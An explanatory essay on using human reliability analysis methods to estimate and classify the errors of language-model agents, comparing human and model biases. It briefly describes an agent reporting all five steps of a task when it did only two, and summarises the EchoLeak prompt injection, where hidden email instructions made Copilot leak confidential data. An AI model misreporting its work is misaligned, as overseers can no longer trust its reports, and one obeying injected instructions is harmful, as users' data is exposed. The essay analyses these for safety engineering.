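# Language-model agents and human operators as sources of error: where the comparison holds and where it fails

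## What is human reliability analysis, and why consider it for AI agents?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for working out which errors people could make in a task and how probable those errors are. Analysts first used it on military systems in the 1960s, then in nuclear power plants, and later in aerospace and the oil industry. They usually apply it to operators, such as control-room workers or pilots, whose actions can start or stop an accident. The result is usually an error probability, which is the expected number of failures at a task divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An operator who misreads a gauge once in a thousand readings has an error probability of 0.001 for that task.

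Software agents built on large language models now do some work of the same general kind. They read instructions, look things up, choose a next step and carry it out through other programs. Anyone who includes such an agent in a safety analysis has to decide what sort of component it is. Engineers have well-developed methods for analyzing machines that wear out, programs that contain faults and people who err, and an agent resembles each of these in some respects. Whether the methods made for people suit an agent depends on how those methods work and what they assume.

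### Hardware, software and people in a risk assessment

HRA is normally part of a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how a plant or other system can come to harm and how often. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a pump stopping, and draws an event tree, which reads from left to right and splits at each point where a safety function either works or fails. A fault tree then traces each failure to its causes, using OR gates where any one cause is enough and AND gates where all of them must occur together.

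For every component in these trees, the analyst needs to know the probability that it fails in a given way under given conditions, and how that failure relates to the others. For example, suppose a plant's main cooling pump stops once in ten years, the backup pump fails to start automatically on one demand in 100, and the operator who should then start it by hand fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, the plant loses cooling 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. But if the fault in the automatic start also blanks the display the operator relies on, the operator will almost certainly fail too, and the plant loses cooling about once in 1,000 years. The individual failure rates are the same, but the first calculation used P(A) × P(B) when it should have used P(A given B) × P(B), where A is the operator's failure and B is the failure of the automatic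 start.

Hardware is the easiest case. Pumps and valves fail because material corrodes, cracks or wears thin, and two pumps of the same design usually don't break on the same day. Engineers therefore treat the time of failure as random and estimate a failure rate from the records of many units. This randomness also makes a spare useful. If one pump fails to start once in 100 demands, two independent pumps both fail once in 10,000. Real pairs fail together more often because they share a design and a maintenance crew. Analysts correct for this with models of common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason. The simplest, the beta-factor model, assigns a fixed fraction of a unit's failures to causes that disable the whole group. If that fraction is one tenth, the two pumps fail together about once in 1,000 demands.

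Software does not wear out. A fault in a program is there from the time someone writes it, and the program fails whenever the triggering input and internal state recur, on every machine that runs the same code. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and a second identical computer does not protect against it. Software also hardly has a failure rate in the hardware sense, because the day-to-day variation comes from how often outside conditions trigger the fault. Safety engineers mostly rely on evidence about how a team specified, wrote and tested the program, and on backups that work on a different principle. When they do assign a failure probability to software, it depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the code.

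Human error fits neither pattern well. A trained person may do a task correctly 999 times and get it wrong on the thousandth with nothing visibly different, which looks random, but the error rate depends heavily on circumstances such as time, training and the quality of the instructions. People can fail by omitting a required action or by performing a wrong or unnecessary one. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits the engineer Alan Swain with this distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission. An operator may also notice a slip and undo it, or recover a machine that has failed by itself, so a person appears in the trees both as a source of failure and as a remedy for it.

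### The steps of an analysis

Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design* divides HRA into three phases: identifying the sources of error, modeling them within the overall risk model, and quantifying them. An analyst who stops before quantification has done a qualitative HRA, which has much in common with an ordinary search for root causes.

To identify possible errors, the analyst first breaks the task into actions. To start the backup pump by hand, the operator has to notice the alarm, recognise that the automatic start has failed, find the right page of the procedure, turn the right switch and confirm that water is flowing. The analyst then asks what could go wrong at each action. The operator might overlook the alarm among twenty others, misread it as a sensor fault, or turn the neighbouring switch. For each action the analyst also notes the performance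 shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. A guide sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005 lists 15, including workload, the suitability of procedures, the complexity of the diagnosis and the time available compared with the time required. The number varies by method, and Boring found as few as three and as many as 50.

In the modelling phase, the analyst adds the errors that matter to the fault tree or event tree, alongside hardware failures. The analyst usually combines several small slips into one "human failure event", such as "operator fails to start the backup pump in time".

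Most methods then quantify error in a similar way. The analyst takes a nominal error probability, which is a default rate for that type of task, and multiplies it by a number for each shaping factor. The number is below one if the condition helps, above one if it hurts, and one if it makes no difference. The analyst then corrects for dependence and recovery. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, since an operator who has misunderstood the situation will tend to get the next action wrong too. Recovery means that some of the errors will be caught before they affect the plant, for example because a low flow reading prompts the operator to look again or a colleague checks each switch. The analyst has to be careful about how much credit to give a colleague's check, because two people who know and trust each other may share the same misunderstanding.

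### THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS

Methods differ mainly in where they get their error probabilities. Swain developed the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP) from the early 1960s and published it with Henry Guttmann as a handbook in 1983. The analyst splits a task into small actions and looks up the closest match for each in tables. THERP also supplies formulas for dependence between the actions. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), by J. C. Williams, replaces the long tables with a short list of generic task types, whose error probabilities the analyst adjusts for "error-producing conditions".

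SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, goes further in that direction. It has only two task types, diagnosis and action, and eight shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman traced most of its multipliers to THERP, an older method.

The most recent of the four is IDHEAS, which NRC staff developed because analysts had begun to apply HRA to situations that earlier methods did not cover, such as external events and the use of emergency equipment. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes the version for everyday use. Analysts using it examine an action under five headings, from detection to coordination between teams, and weigh 20 influencing factors. They separately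 estimate the probability that someone perceives, thinks or acts wrongly and the probability that a correct response takes longer than the time available.

### A worked SPAR-H example

Return to the operator who must start the backup pump, and suppose that the alarm is unexpected, the operator is new to the job, and the written procedure is ambiguous. SPAR-H gives diagnosis a nominal error probability of 0.01. "Diagnosis" here covers all the mental work, down to the bare decision to act. The worksheets in the method's manual of 2005, NUREG/CR-6883, set the multipliers for diagnosis at 2 for high stress, 10 for low experience and 5 for procedures that exist but are poor. Together they make 100, and

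0.01 × 2 × 10 × 5 = 1.0

which would mean that the operator is certain to fail. With one more adverse factor the "probability" would exceed one. The manual therefore supplies a correction, in which N is the nominal probability and C the product of the multipliers:

error probability = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For the new operator this gives 1.0 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1.0 / 1.99, or about 0.50.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A nominal probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. A hundredfold increase makes the odds 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success. No multiplier can raise the probability above 1. When N × C is small, the denominator is close to one and the correction makes little difference.

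SPAR-H treats turning the switch as a separate step, and gives a simple action such as pressing a button a nominal error probability of 0.001. Assuming for simplicity that nothing degrades the action, the chance that the operator fails at either step is 0.5025 + 0.001 − (0.5025 × 0.001), still about 0.50. Using that figure instead of one failure in 20 for the invented plant above raises the frequency of cooling loss from once in 20,000 years to once in 2,000.

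The manual's worksheets call for the correction once three or more factors count against the operator, while Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, apply it where the plain product might exceed one. They also warn against counting one influence twice, and stress often results from things that already have their own multipliers, such as poor training and poor procedures. An analyst who drops stress for this reason has two adverse factors left and a plain product of 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5, with no correction to apply. Counting stress gives practically the same answer. The 0.50 isn't precise to two decimal places, but "about as likely as not" is a fair reading of it.

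### What an agent is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token; at zero, the program always picks that token.

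The prompt is the text a developer or user supplies, such as instructions, data and sometimes examples. The context is all the text the model can draw on at a given step, including the prompt, the conversation so far, anything tools have returned and the model's own earlier output. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps using tools, such as a database or a command line. The model outputs a request to use a tool, a surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the updated context. This loop runs until the model outputs a final answer or the program halts it. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout, and a company can run thousands of copies with the same weights at once.

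Suppose an agent is merging duplicate customer records. It searches the database, compares two entries, merges them and checks the result. If the search returns two different people with the same name, the agent may merge their records by mistake. On another run from the same prompt, sampling may produce a different query, a different list and a correct merge. The same input can therefore have a failure probability between zero and one. This doesn't fit well with the usual account of a software fault, in which the same input in the same state always causes the same failure. Setting the temperature to zero brings the agent's behaviour closer to that account.

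### AI as equipment and AI as operator

HRA specialists have already considered AI, but mostly as part of the human operator's surroundings. The techniques that Xiao and colleagues review use AI to detect errors in real time, estimate an operator's state and support the analyst. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) come closer to the present question in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. They consider AI that assists a person by supporting decisions or taking over some tasks, and see three difficulties for the established methods.

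The first difficulty is quantification. HRA methods use fixed categories for task types and conditions, and none of them is for AI. Analysts are also unlikely to understand the AI fully, and if the system keeps learning, any analysis of it will soon be out of date. The second difficulty is the change in the human role. People who supervise a system that rarely fails may gradually lose skill and attention until their oversight is only nominal. An analyst will find this drift hard to quantify and may well judge it too optimistically. The third difficulty is indirect effects, through training that has to keep pace with the system and through changes in staffing, status and workplace culture.

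Skogstad and colleagues offer several stopgaps for quantification. An analyst could count the AI as part of the human-machine interface (which in SPAR-H already includes the adequacy of software), as a source of task complexity, or under the operator's training. They also consider what to do if analysts someday treat the AI more like a person than like software, though they say this "seems like science fiction at the moment". Even then, the AI would enter the analysis only as a teammate, under the factor for teamwork. It would alter the error probability of the human beside it but have none of its own. Skogstad and colleagues see no human actions left to assess once the human has left the decision loop altogether. An agent that works alone leaves no human in that loop, but someone still has to estimate how often it will fail.

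The argument for treating an agent as an operator starts from its position in the event tree. If an agent reads the alarm, consults the procedure and starts the pump, the tree has the same branch as it would for a person, and that branch still needs a probability. HRA analysts work from the task, the ways it can go wrong and the conditions that make each way more likely, without needing to see inside the operator's brain. Much the same holds for networks with billions of parameters, whose decisions Skogstad and colleagues call hard, if not impossible, to understand or to predict reliably. An ambiguous procedure or a misleading reading can plausibly throw an agent off as it does a person, and an agent can check the flow after starting the pump and try again, so the analysis can include recovery too. The vocabulary may also carry over. One definition that Xiao and colleagues cite makes human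 error any significant deviation from an expected standard of human performance, and it covers agents once the word "human" is removed. Task breakdown, error identification and modelling would still be useful even if every number in the HRA handbooks turned out to be wrong for agents.

The first objection to using HRA for agents is that its multipliers describe people. The multiplier of 10 for low experience summarises how novices compare with trained staff, and the multiplier of 2 for stress describes how people perform under threat; neither has an obvious meaning for a language model. Skogstad and colleagues consider a milder case, where AI is only a condition of a person's work, and object that the existing values were not set with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and factors. The structure of the analysis is also in doubt. Operators differ from one another, but copies of one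 model share every weight, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead them all, as a software fault would. A change of wording too slight for an operator to notice may change an agent's success rate, and a supplier can replace every copy overnight with a new version. The worksheet can also mislead, because an analyst who enters "stress" or "fatigue" for an agent adopts an explanation as well as a number. Finally, borrowing HRA may be unnecessary. It relies on generic tables largely because serious accidents are rare and no plant can put its crew through the same emergency a thousand times, but an engineer can run an agent on a simulated version of one task a thousand times and count the failures.

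## Do agents make the kinds of mistakes people make?

Using methods made for people on agents would be easier to defend if agents made the same kinds of mistakes as people. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this by giving people and language models the same questions. In nearly all of their experiments, the model answers one question at a time, without tools. An agent's run is a chain of such answers, so the results are relevant to agents, but they don't cover errors that arise between steps. The experiments also test judgement, which would count as diagnosis under SPAR-H. They don't test slips, such as when an operator knows the right switch but turns the one next to it.

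### Believable conclusions

The longest-studied similarity is the content effect, in which people reason better when the logically correct answer is also believable. For example, many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true: "All valves are metal parts, some metal parts are rusty, therefore some valves are rusty." The argument is invalid because the rusty parts need not be valves. Replacing "rusty" with "coins" keeps the logic the same but makes the conclusion false, and hardly anyone accepts it.

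Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new puzzles of this sort for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. In 2023 they gave three kinds of puzzle to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, and to 625 people online, plus another 360 for the hardest kind. On simple comparisons (if puddles are bigger than seas, which is smaller?), people and models were mostly right, and believability made no detectable difference to accuracy. On arguments like the one about valves, both tended to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable. The models were also significantly more likely to get an individual argument wrong if people found it hard.

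The hardest puzzle was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do better if the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found this advantage for realistic rules in their human participants and clearly in three of the five models, with a weaker sign of it in the other two. When people chose wrongly, they mostly picked the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did so less often, and more often picked an irrelevant card like the F. This difference partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers. It still matters for a safety analysis, because two operators who fail equally often can do very different damage if they make different mistakes.

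### Hard for both

More recent experiments use everyday situations instead of logic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) asked 142 people and 46 models to complete short scenes with one of two options. In one scene, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the options are that the soup gets warmer or colder. People averaged 71% correct. The model that matched them best, Google's small, open gemma-4-12b, averaged 61%. Across 22 groups of questions, sorted by subject and format, how strongly the model leaned towards the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

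Small changes in content greatly changed people's answers. With coffee on the table, 79% of people said that it gets colder, but with stew fewer than 1% did. The model's answers were even more sensitive to such substitutions and followed the human pattern moderately well (a correlation of 0.40). Inattention doesn't explain the human errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their wrong answers when asked the same questions again. But some of these answers may not be errors, since someone who reads about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that a person is about to heat the stew.

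To say that two reasoners fail on the same items, one has to allow for how often they would do so by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses a measure called error consistency for this purpose. If a model is right on a fraction m of the items and people on a fraction p, and their errors are independent, they will agree (both right or both wrong) on a fraction

c = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

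of them. Error consistency is the agreement beyond c, divided by the most there could be, 1 − c. Suppose an agent and an operator each get 80 of 100 items right. Independent errors would give c = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, with four items that both miss. If they in fact both miss 12, they agree on 84 items, and the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

The eight extra joint failures matter wherever a person reviews an agent's work. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short stories to 120 people and eight models, who had to choose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. People were right 78.8% of the time on average. On the items that the model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, they were right only 47.8% of the time. An analyst who treated the two as independent would expect a human reviewer to catch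 nearly four in five of the model's errors, when the true figure could be below one in two. (Arthur's participants answered afresh and did not review the model's answers, which might go better or worse.)

Flawed items could explain part of this. With two options, 47.8% means that people were split almost evenly, as they would be if the item were ambiguous or the official answer wrong. Such an item would trip up any two reasoners, however different. Arthur drew the items from a public collection whose makers had also used an earlier language model to filter them for difficulty.

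On moral questions, models tend to err in the same direction as people, but more strongly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the known human preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, than the participants did. A second study with 490 people found the omission bias again. It also found that all models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question described the choice, so a model might answer "no" to both "Do you intervene?" and "Do you stand back?". People showed no such tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that, in a further set of more everyday dilemmas, the models again showed both biases and the human participants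 showed neither.

### What changed with reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long intermediate text before they answer. These reasoning models make some of the human-like errors much less often. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measures the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The gap was 46.9 percentage points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a small gap, though, since a "thinking" version of Qwen3 still had one of 28 points.

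The stronger models in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment also differed from the human pattern. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the everyday scenes right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human average, and their answers predicted human answers less well than those of weaker models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* also reports a difference from people, in cases where two independent causes can produce one effect. For example, an alarm might sound because the water is low or because the sensor is broken. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns that the sensor is broken should think low water less likely than before, but people typically adjust too little. Most of the models did not make this mistake and reasoned in a more rule-like way.

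Models still show anchoring, the human tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number, even an irrelevant one. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested anchoring and five other biases on seven models, some with reasoning and some without, using 30 workplace scenarios and 12,350 calls. Each scenario came with and without the biasing feature, and the score is the shift between the two as a fraction of the answer scale. Anchoring averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an eleven-point scale, and appeared in every model. Framing scored −0.336. People tend to choose a sure thing when they read about gains and to gamble when they read about losses, but these models shifted in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (throwing good money after bad) also leaned away from the human direction in all seven models, but because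 each bias had only five scenarios, Kraishan counts only framing as reliably reversed.

If anchoring came from hasty judgement, more deliberation should weaken it. Kraishan recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used and found no model in which biases reliably shrank as reasoning increased. But the range was narrow. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens whatever limit Kraishan requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Kraishan also didn't test people, so the "human direction" is the one expected from the psychological literature. The scenarios come from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Malberg and colleagues found mostly human-like biases in 20 earlier models, and Kraishan can't say whether the difference in results comes from the newer models, the choice of scenarios or the scoring. No one has yet compared the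 reversal with human results on the same five framing scenarios.

A bias can be present without changing the decision. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model named Jev, includes a reworded framing task in which the model chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. But the probabilities it assigned to the options shifted strongly with the framing. An engineer who counted only choices would miss this bias, which might change the outcome of a slightly closer decision.

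### Errors that follow the text

Some errors are hard to match with human ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that learning to predict text affects how language models perform even on tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. Their main evidence was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when the correct answer was probable text. In one task, the models had to swap certain words in a sentence with their neighbours. They were most accurate when the result was a grammatical sentence, though the swapping procedure was the same.

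McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one test, o1 decoded messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 92% when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 47% when it was an improbable one. The model did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still less accurate on the rare versions when the tasks were harder. For example, it sorted words that all begin with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order, and it decoded improbable messages better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version.

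Expectation misleads people too. A proofreader sees the word that ought to be there, and someone decoding a message may guess its ending. But a person decoding a shift cipher with a pencil and a written alphabet does the same work for every letter, and finds a shift of 12 places no harder than one of 13. An agent's accuracy varies within a single task depending on how probable the right answer is. In a plant, the right answer is often an improbable string, such as an unusual valve number or an instruction that departs from the standard one. None of the eight shaping factors in SPAR-H covers this effect. Experience and training comes closest, but an analyst rates an operator's experience of a task as a whole.

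A model can also fail to use facts that it can state. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare pairs of items on ten kinds of quantity, such as the length of rivers and the population of cities. They also asked for each item's figure separately. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures, and following the figures would have given more correct answers. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers built a balanced set of pairs that independently varied the order of the names, their fame, their association with words like "longest" and the accuracy of the model's figures. Order mattered most. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25 when the larger item was also the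 more famous.

The effect of fame has an obvious human parallel, since people also guess that the city they have heard of is the bigger one. The effect of order is stranger. Lehmann and colleagues tested no people, but someone who can give both lengths correctly would hardly pick the shorter river because it came first. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes order effects partly to the architecture. The network processes each token using only the earlier text, which favours some positions whatever the training data contain. When Lehmann and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, all of them shifted towards using the figures. This probably helps because once both lengths are written down, only a simple comparison remains. Kraishan's scenarios offered no such calculation.

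### Do like errors have like causes?

Suppose an operator and an agent both read an early, wrong estimate of a leak, and both keep their later estimates too close to it. Data on operators' anchoring may or may not apply to the agent, depending on why the agent made this mistake.

A model that shows a human bias may have copied it from people. Training text is full of human judgements, including biased ones, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce some of the bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a causal test of where biases arise, which varied the randomness of training and then compared the influence of the original training text with that of the later instruction data. The original training had more effect on the pattern of biases, which is consistent with copying. But people and models may instead have developed the bias independently, under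 a similar pressure. Lampinen and colleagues point out that most of what people encounter, and most of what models read, is believable, so relying on believability is usually a good bet for both. A model would develop the bias this way during its original training too, so the test does not decide between the two explanations.

A model's training data may also include the test itself. The puzzle about a bat and a ball that together cost £1.10, with the bat costing a pound more, appears all over the internet with both its solution (five pence) and the usual wrong answer (ten). *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* compares adapted versions of such puzzles with the originals. Jev answered all nine correctly, 500 times each, but the average probability it gave to the right answer fell from 97.8% on a question about overtaking someone in a race to 90.5% on a version about cycling. On two other adapted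 puzzles, the differences were within about two and a half points, and Jev did better on the adapted version of one of them. Memory of the exact wording therefore explains little of Jev's success here. Familiarity with the type of puzzle could explain much more, and changing the names and numbers does not remove it.

Studdiford and Lupyan also intervened inside the models. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that responded most to incidental content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and those that responded most to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the model's resemblance to people, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. They conclude that models resemble people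 because they match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning does much the same. The experiment supports the claim about models well, but it supports the claim about people only by analogy, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person. A model that had merely copied human answers might well rely on content-sensitive heads too, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the resemblance comes from copying or from a pressure that models and people share. Arthur cites critics of a related line of research who likewise doubt that matching behaviour shows that the brain and the model run the same procedure.

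A better test of whether people and models share a cause of error, in this case haste, is to change that cause and see whether both respond. Lampinen and colleagues' participants who took longer over the card puzzle were more accurate, but Kraishan's models did not become less biased with more reasoning. The tasks were different, and the slower participants may have been more able or more careful, but so far the evidence is against attributing a model's anchoring to haste.

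These explanations justify borrowing different amounts from research on human error. If a model has only memorised a test, its result doesn't help predict its behaviour on a new task, whether the memorised answer was right or wrong. If it has copied human habits, an analyst has reason to test for known human errors, but not to use the multipliers. A deadline might worsen an operator's anchoring by cutting short the checking, but a model that reproduces the judgements of anchored writers does no such checking. Later training can also change copied habits, which is one possible explanation for the reversed framing effect.

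An analyst could infer more if operators and agents shared a trade-off. If both rely on what is usually true, a rare fault that looks like a common one should mislead both, and the analyst could carry over the direction of that effect and perhaps a ranking of situations from easier to harder. The analyst would still need to measure the size of the effect, since a correlation between rankings doesn't measure differences in accuracy. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, the model that matched the human ranking best was ten points less accurate than people, while DeepSeek-R1 was 19 points more accurate.

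The error rates in the HRA tables are even further from what these experiments measured. The experiments mostly used puzzles that ordinary people recruited online fail between a fifth and half of the time, or more often. SPAR-H's default failure rate for diagnosis is one in 100. None of the experiments tested people or models on practised work with error rates that low, where the remaining failures may have quite different causes.

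## Can human error taxonomies classify agent errors?

An agent that merges the wrong customer records may have misunderstood its instructions, lost track of one of them, or planned the right merge and then entered the wrong record number. Analysts sort human errors along the same lines, partly because people catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, describes a study in which students solving mathematical problems noticed 83% of their execution errors, such as wrong calculations, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were 9% of all their errors but 29% of the errors left at the end. A human reliability analysis that gives credit for recovery should therefore distinguish between kinds of error, for agents as much as for people.

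### How analysts sort human errors

The best-known taxonomy of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason, who built on work by Donald Norman. It starts from the person's plan. Suppose an operator has to start a backup pump. If she turns the neighbouring switch by accident, that is a slip. If a phone call interrupts her and she forgets to open a valve, that is a lapse. In both cases the plan was right, but she didn't carry it out correctly. If she attributes an alarm to a faulty sensor and decides to do nothing, that is a mistake, because the plant would lack cooling even if she followed her plan perfectly. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, such as skipping a required second check to save time. *OntoPret* (2025), a formal vocabulary for machines that interpret human behaviour, includes these types because a machine should respond differently to a slip than to a deliberate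 shortcut.

Jens Rasmussen's scheme sorts errors by the kind of thinking a task requires. In the 1970s, he and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time, they relied on practised skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When that wasn't enough, they applied rules they had learned on the job, such as first checking that the device is plugged in. When no rule fitted, they reasoned from general knowledge of electronics. A mistake can therefore be rule-based or knowledge-based, and the two may need different remedies.

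Aviation accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers other people as well as the one who erred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) summarises its four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. If an operator flips the wrong switch, the precondition might be poor lighting, the unsafe supervision might be an understaffed shift, and the organizational influence might be a budget cut.

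IDHEAS sorts errors by the function that failed. An operator may fail to detect an alarm, understand it, decide on the right response or carry out that response, and teams may fail to coordinate.

### From human causes to agent causes

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error well known in aviation maintenance, and proposes an agent counterpart for each.

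| Cause of human error | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Lack of communication | The agent receives too little information, or its output is incomplete, wrong or hard to interpret |
| Lack of teamwork | The agent fits poorly with the other agents in the system |
| Lack of assertiveness | The output isn't relevant enough for whatever uses it next |
| Complacency | The agent relies on its training when newer information calls for a change |
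| Fatigue | The task needs more context than the agent can process |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the model can respond |
| Lack of knowledge | The agent lacks the right reference material, or the model's information is out of date |
| Lack of resources | The agent has no access to the software interface it needs |
| Lack of awareness | The model's training data ended before recent developments |
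| Distraction | Something in the context draws attention away from the rules |
| Pressure | Speed takes priority over accuracy |
| Norms | Norms absorbed in training conflict with the rules |

Some of these matches are close. An operator with an old manual and an agent with old reference material fail for much the same reason, and both need the current document. Others share little more than a name. In a maintenance crew, lack of assertiveness means that someone sees a problem and doesn't speak up. The agent error matched to it is output that the next program can't use, which needs a different fix.

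The meanings of the categories also shift within the paper. In the table, "pressure" means putting speed before accuracy, but elsewhere Bellay and colleagues apply it to an agent that carries out two steps of a five-step cyber-attack and reports all five. An agent whose training data ended too early fits both "lack of knowledge" and "lack of awareness". Two people using the table could easily classify the same failure differently. Bellay and colleagues present the table as a proposal for research and do not test whether people would agree on how to classify failures.

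Ezell and colleagues borrow the structure of the human schemes more than their lists of causes. They divide the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, and include its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the surrounding program that passes text and tool requests back and forth). Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a web page with false information, are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's behaviour and come last in the chain of causes. As with HFACS, an investigator works back from the final act to the conditions behind it.

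Ezell and colleagues classify cognitive errors by four functions, following Xing and colleagues, who worked on IDHEAS: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their example is a coding agent that adds payments through Stripe to a website. The agent fails at observation if it overlooks an existing route in the code and plans a duplicate, and at understanding if it misses that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It fails at decision-making if it builds its own form for card details when Stripe's ready-made one is safer, and at action execution if it leaves out error handling while writing the code. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe observable flaws and do not assume human-like cognition.

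The paper also applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error can't be determined from public information. It may have been a failure of understanding, if Copilot didn't distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or a failure of decision-making, if it did distinguish them and complied anyway. Filtering the email would help in either case.

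Ezell and colleagues leave out the fifth IDHEAS function, coordination between teams. This is a serious gap for systems in which several agents share a task, because researchers find that many failures in such systems are failures of coordination.

### Taxonomies built from agent records

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from records of agents at work rather than from psychology. Their taxonomy, MAST, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, in three groups. System design failures include disobeying the task specification and repeating a step. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and accepting output without an adequate check. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a breakdown in which the three groups account for about 42%, 37% and 21%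 of failures.

To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 records over three rounds, refining the definitions as they went, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa has the same formula as error consistency, but uses the annotators' labels instead of right and wrong answers. If chance alone would produce agreement on 20% of labels, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed on about 90% of them (0.2 + 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.904). On systems that the annotators had not used to refine the definitions, kappa was 0.79, or about 83% agreement under the same assumption. A language model's labels had a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels when its prompt included examples, and 0.58 when it did not.

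This is much better evidence of reliability than there is for the dirty-dozen table, and Panko says a taxonomy has failed if different people can't apply it in the same way. But annotators can agree on a label without knowing the cause. An agent may repeat a step because the scaffolding has deleted the record of the first attempt, or because the agent has wrongly concluded that the first attempt failed. Both are "step repetition" in MAST, though only the second is a mistake in Reason's sense. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues more generally that published categories depend on how finely researchers choose to sort failures, and are a noisy stand-in for underlying failure modes that nobody can measure directly. Finer sorting also makes agreement harder. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models judged the same outputs using the same definitions and still disagreed about the detailed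 causes of failure.

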